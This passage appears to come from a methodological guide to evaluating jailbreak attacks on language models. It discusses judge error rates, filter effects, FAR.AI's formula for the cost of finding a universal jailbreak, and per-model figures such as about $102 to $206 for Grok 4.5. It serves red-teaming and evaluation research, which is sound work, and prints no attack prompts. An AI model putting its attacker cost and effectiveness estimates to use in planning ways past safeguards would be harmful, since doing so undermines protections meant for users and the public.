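The true uplift is 0.8 points. If the judge's false positive rate rose from 2% to 2.8% under attack, a useless attack would appear to have about the same uplift, and no realistic calibration set could measure such a small change. But only about 100 responses are flagged, so people can read them all and remove the false positives from both arms, whatever the judge's error rates.

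The tester should also label a random sample of the responses that the judge passed, to estimate how many harmful ones it missed. If people read 300 of these from the attacked arm and find no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the missed share is about 3/300, or 1%. Together with the 17 confirmed cases, that puts the attacked rate between roughly 0.9% and 1.8%. This range is wide for such a small rate, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling prompts.

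At these rates, a few human mistakes also matter. FAR.AI's audit included 100 random responses from GPT-5.5. The automated evaluator flagged two, both wrongly. The first human labellers called five others jailbreaks, so the evaluator appeared to have missed every real one. The relabelling described earlier overturned all five. Stopping after the first round would have given a harmful rate of 5% instead of 0%.

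Safety filters outside the model cause another problem. For Claude Fable 5, *AI Security Leaderboard* found that the provider's system rejected every plain request before the model could answer. A tester should count a rejected request as safe, because dropping it would remove the prompts that the system protects best. But a rejected request gives the judge no response to flag by mistake. If an attack gets past the filter and the model then refuses, the judge can wrongly flag that refusal. False positives can then occur only in the attacked arm, and this differential error is another reason to read every flag.

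### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

For very resistant models, a tester can also estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports this instead of a difference between arms. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by an expert, and called an attack *universal* if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

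Its cost estimate imagines an attacker who tries candidates in random order. The attacker tests each one on 8 requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. The expected cost is

$$\bar c\,\bigl[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\bigr]\times\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\times R$$

Here $\bar c$ is the price of one attempt, $\bar s$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the first test, |*V*| is the number of candidates, and *w*<sub>v</sub> is the estimated chance that candidate *v* passes both tests. *R* is at least 1, and rises if the successful attacks are near-copies of one another. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 5% of candidates pass the first test, the *w*<sub>v</sub> of 1,000 candidates add up to 10, and none of the successful attacks are near-copies. The attacker needs about 13 attempts per candidate and 100 candidates, which costs about $64.

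For Grok 4.5, the estimates ranged from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks, with no universal jailbreak found in biology. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none in any domain and reported a cost above $14,200. The formula gives this lower limit when the sum of *w*<sub>v</sub> is set at 3, the 95% upper limit after no successes. With everything else fixed, the limit would double if FAR.AI tried twice as many attacks and they all failed, so it can't show which of the two models is harder to break.

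The dollar figures also depend on what they measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says Grok 4.5's weakest domain was cyberattacks, at $24. That appears to be total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, whereas the $206 estimates what an attacker would spend to find and confirm one. The announcement also says $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI's broader ranking is more robust, since the models stayed in the same order however FAR.AI varied the assumptions.

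Judge errors affect this measure differently. A 2% false positive rate can hardly make a useless attack appear to succeed on 75% of requests, but missed jailbreaks are a bigger problem. If the judge misses 24% of successes at random, an attack that works on 90% of requests will appear to work on only 69%, and will usually fail the test. The estimated costs are therefore probably too high. FAR.AI argues that misses don't affect the comparison between models, but its audit found no true jailbreaks of the Claude and GPT models it covered, so it couldn't measure how often the judge misses jailbreaks of those models.

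The two measures can disagree without either being wrong:

| Invented result | Paired difference | Cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| One attack in 1,000 works on every request, and the rest do nothing | 0.1 points, averaged over attacks | Finite, and possibly low |
| Every attack raises the harmful rate from 5% to 25% | 20 points | No universal jailbreak to find |

A paired difference estimates how much a given attack changes a typical response. The cost estimates how hard it is for an attacker with particular tools to find a reusable attack. That cost depends heavily on the attacker's skill. For Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 expert attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which might cost more or less per success.

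### What to report

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that problems with a comparison are often impossible to fix afterwards unless the tester kept very detailed records. A tester can release the labels for every response without releasing the harmful text itself. The report should include:

- The claim, the definition of a harmful response and the population of requests, with a note of anything that changed after testing began.
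- The full table of pairs for each model and attack, and the same tables for the repeated baseline and the harmless rewording. For severity scores, this means every level.
- The number of tries in each arm, the rule for combining them and the sampling settings, along with counts of dropped prompts and of requests that a filter rejected.
- The judge's version and instructions, what it saw, and how many verdicts it gave per response.
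- The judge's sensitivity and specificity in each arm, and for each model in a comparison, with the number of human labels behind each figure and how the tester chose them.
- The number of base prompts, the number of attacked versions of each, and the grouping used in the significance test.
- The raw uplift and the corrected uplift, each with a confidence interval. The interval for the corrected uplift should include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.
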